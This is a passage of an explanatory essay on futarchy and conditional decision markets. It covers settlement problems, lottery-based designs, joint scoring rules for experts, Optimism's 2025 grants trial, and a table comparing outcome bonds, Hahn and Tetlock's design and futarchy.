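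*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that trading can supply the new information. If each trader knows a little about the economy, approval of the clubs shows what the others know. Traders who believe clubs open only in good times will then bid up the forecast with clubs when they hear good news, making the belief come true. The bias is worst when information is scattered among many people, which is also when a market should be most useful. Hanson thinks serious cases are rare. Neither side has measured how often they occur, so a city would be unwise to treat a gap between two prices as the effect of a policy.

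### Bets that never settle

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that if a market doesn't favour a policy, the organiser has to shut that market, because its condition can never come true. Dynomight proves that no change to the payouts can solve the problem under this rule. Suppose two traders agree that the clubs would succeed 70 per cent of the time when the market approves them. In situations where the market rejects them, one trader thinks the clubs would succeed 60 per cent of the time and the other thinks 10 per cent. Both will pay 70p, because they get a refund whenever the market rejects the clubs.

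Cancelled bets also tie up money. Suppose a five-year contract on the clubs trades at 50p, a trader thinks it should be 70p, and there is an even chance of cancellation. The trader expects to get back 60p on average, but 50p in a savings account at 4 per cent would grow to almost 61p. The price could therefore stay 20p too low because no one would gain by correcting it, unless the exchange paid interest on deposits.

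A lottery would let some of these bets settle. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward dishonest forecasts, but that a rule giving every option some chance can reward honest ones. The city could still give the option with the best forecast a very high chance. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a similar scheme for predicting whether scientific studies would hold up when repeated. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being repeated, bets on the repeated studies pay 20 times as much, to make up for the lower chance of settlement, and the other bets pay nothing. Adopting public policies at random could do a great deal of harm, unlike repeating studies at random.

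Hanson's less disruptive suggestion is to reject, by lottery, 5 per cent of the policies that the government would otherwise have adopted. For the youth clubs, this would work best with a separate contract that settles only if the city decided to open the clubs and the lottery stopped it. In those cases there is a 75 per cent chance that times are good, so the contract's price would imply a 70 per cent chance of halving crime, the same as with the clubs. The city would then know that the clubs had no effect. If there were no separate contract, the lottery would raise the estimated chance of halving crime without the clubs only from 50 to 51 per cent.

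Hahn and Tetlock also propose contracts that settle only in the rare cases decided at random, leaving the government free to choose the rest of the time. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that this makes manipulation cheap. Suppose a lottery decides 1 per cent of cases and the government follows the higher price in 80 per cent of the others. A company that wanted a public contract could risk nearly 160 times the contract's value on false bids and still break even on average, because its bets would almost never settle. Larger payouts, as in *Replication Markets*, would remove this advantage, but traders would have to set aside enough money to cover them.

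The essay also claims that traders would still price in the government's use of the forecasts. This seems mistaken if the contracts settle only after a lottery, since the government's other decisions then don't affect the payouts.

### Paying forecasters jointly

A small panel of experts could replace an open market, but experts paid for accuracy may prefer predictable policies. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example that also fits the crime goal. Suppose programme A has a 50 per cent chance of halving crime and programme B has a 25 per cent chance. An expert's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the expert is honest, the city chooses A and the expert's average score is −0.69. If the expert says that A has only a 20 per cent chance, the city chooses B and the average score rises to −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

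Hudson's solution is to pay each expert according to how much better they score than the others. Two honest experts then receive the same amount whichever programme the city chooses, so neither gains by steering the city towards B. Suppose one of them lies about A, and the city believes the more optimistic forecast for each programme. The city still chooses A, and the liar scores worse than the honest expert and loses money.

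The main proof assumes that the experts all know the true probabilities. The scheme also doesn't help when experts have other reasons to want a particular decision, as the flood forecasters with ties to builders do. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows that a city can get honest forecasts from such an expert by compensating them, but only if it knows what the expert stands to gain.

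### Trials in 2025

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls using markets for real decisions a hard problem in general. The main recent trial took place at Optimism, a blockchain organisation that gives grants to software projects. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market and an existing grants council each chose five of the same 22 projects. The goal was to increase, over 84 days, the value of users' deposits in the projects.

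The market and the council selected two of the same projects. Deposits in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than in the council's five, mostly because of one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. The market also selected the worst performer of all the chosen projects. It forecast that deposits in its five would grow by a total of about $239 million, but they grew by about $31 million. The market used play money, which may explain some of the error, since nobody lost real money by being too optimistic.

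The council objected that it had no information about how the projects would use the grants. It added, in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when measured in the cryptocurrency ether, so rising prices accounted for much of the project's apparent success. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect its usual applications.

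A more basic flaw was that forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant, but the market didn't compare this with growth without one. A project that would gain $50 million either way would therefore rank above one that a grant would lift from zero to $20 million. In a follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, the grants' apparent effect disappeared once analysts allowed for earlier trends in each project. There were too few projects to prove that the grants failed, but the market's lead over the council is very weak evidence that the market spent the money better.

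Other tests show even less. Manifold users used conditional markets to choose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match and won 4–3, but choosing at random would win such a match half the time. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (Weidener and Shilina, 2025) found that futarchy would have agreed with the past decisions it examined at a research-funding group. However, Weidener and Shilina used no traders and estimated the outcomes themselves, already knowing what the group had decided.

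### Comparing the designs

| | Outcome bond | Hahn and Tetlock's design | Futarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | Active holders and anyone they hire | The firm that wins the auction | Public bodies or others named in the policy |
| What does the price mean? | A mixture of the chance of success, its timing and the cost of work | Expected results with and without a programme; the winning bid helps to show the cost | Expected welfare with and without a policy, which may differ for reasons other than the policy |
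| What must the government commit to? | Paying a fixed sum, perhaps decades later | Paying for each unit of results, and sometimes deciding at random | Following the forecasts, keeping the welfare measure honest, and perhaps rejecting some good policies at random |
| Who can profit from harm? | Short sellers and the issuer | Traders who bet on poor results; the agency also pays less | Traders who bet on low welfare, and anyone who gains from a bad policy |

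Futarchy is probably the most demanding design for a government, which has to give up some control over which policies it adopts. It also gives people a reason to propose policies that benefit themselves. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can make a policy look valuable to traders when it isn't, and concludes that human reviewers still need to screen proposals. A government that used the forecasts only as advice would keep that control, but traders would then have to guess what else officials knew when they decided.

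Hahn and Tetlock's design looks better than an outcome bond for a job like vaccination, where one firm can do the work and an agency can count the results within a few years. The agency could also choose districts by lottery, which would make it much easier to check the forecast of what would happen without the programme. The design's main incentive problem arises if the firm sells too many contracts, whereas an outcome bond has a free-rider problem as soon as several people own it.

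The advantage is smaller for a goal such as thirty years of nuclear peace. A single firm would have to carry the risk for decades, and no one could observe what would have happened without its work. Conditional markets could compare particular treaties, but someone would have to think of the treaties first, and traders would earn nothing for negotiating them. An outcome bond at least offers a reward to people who find a method nobody has yet proposed.
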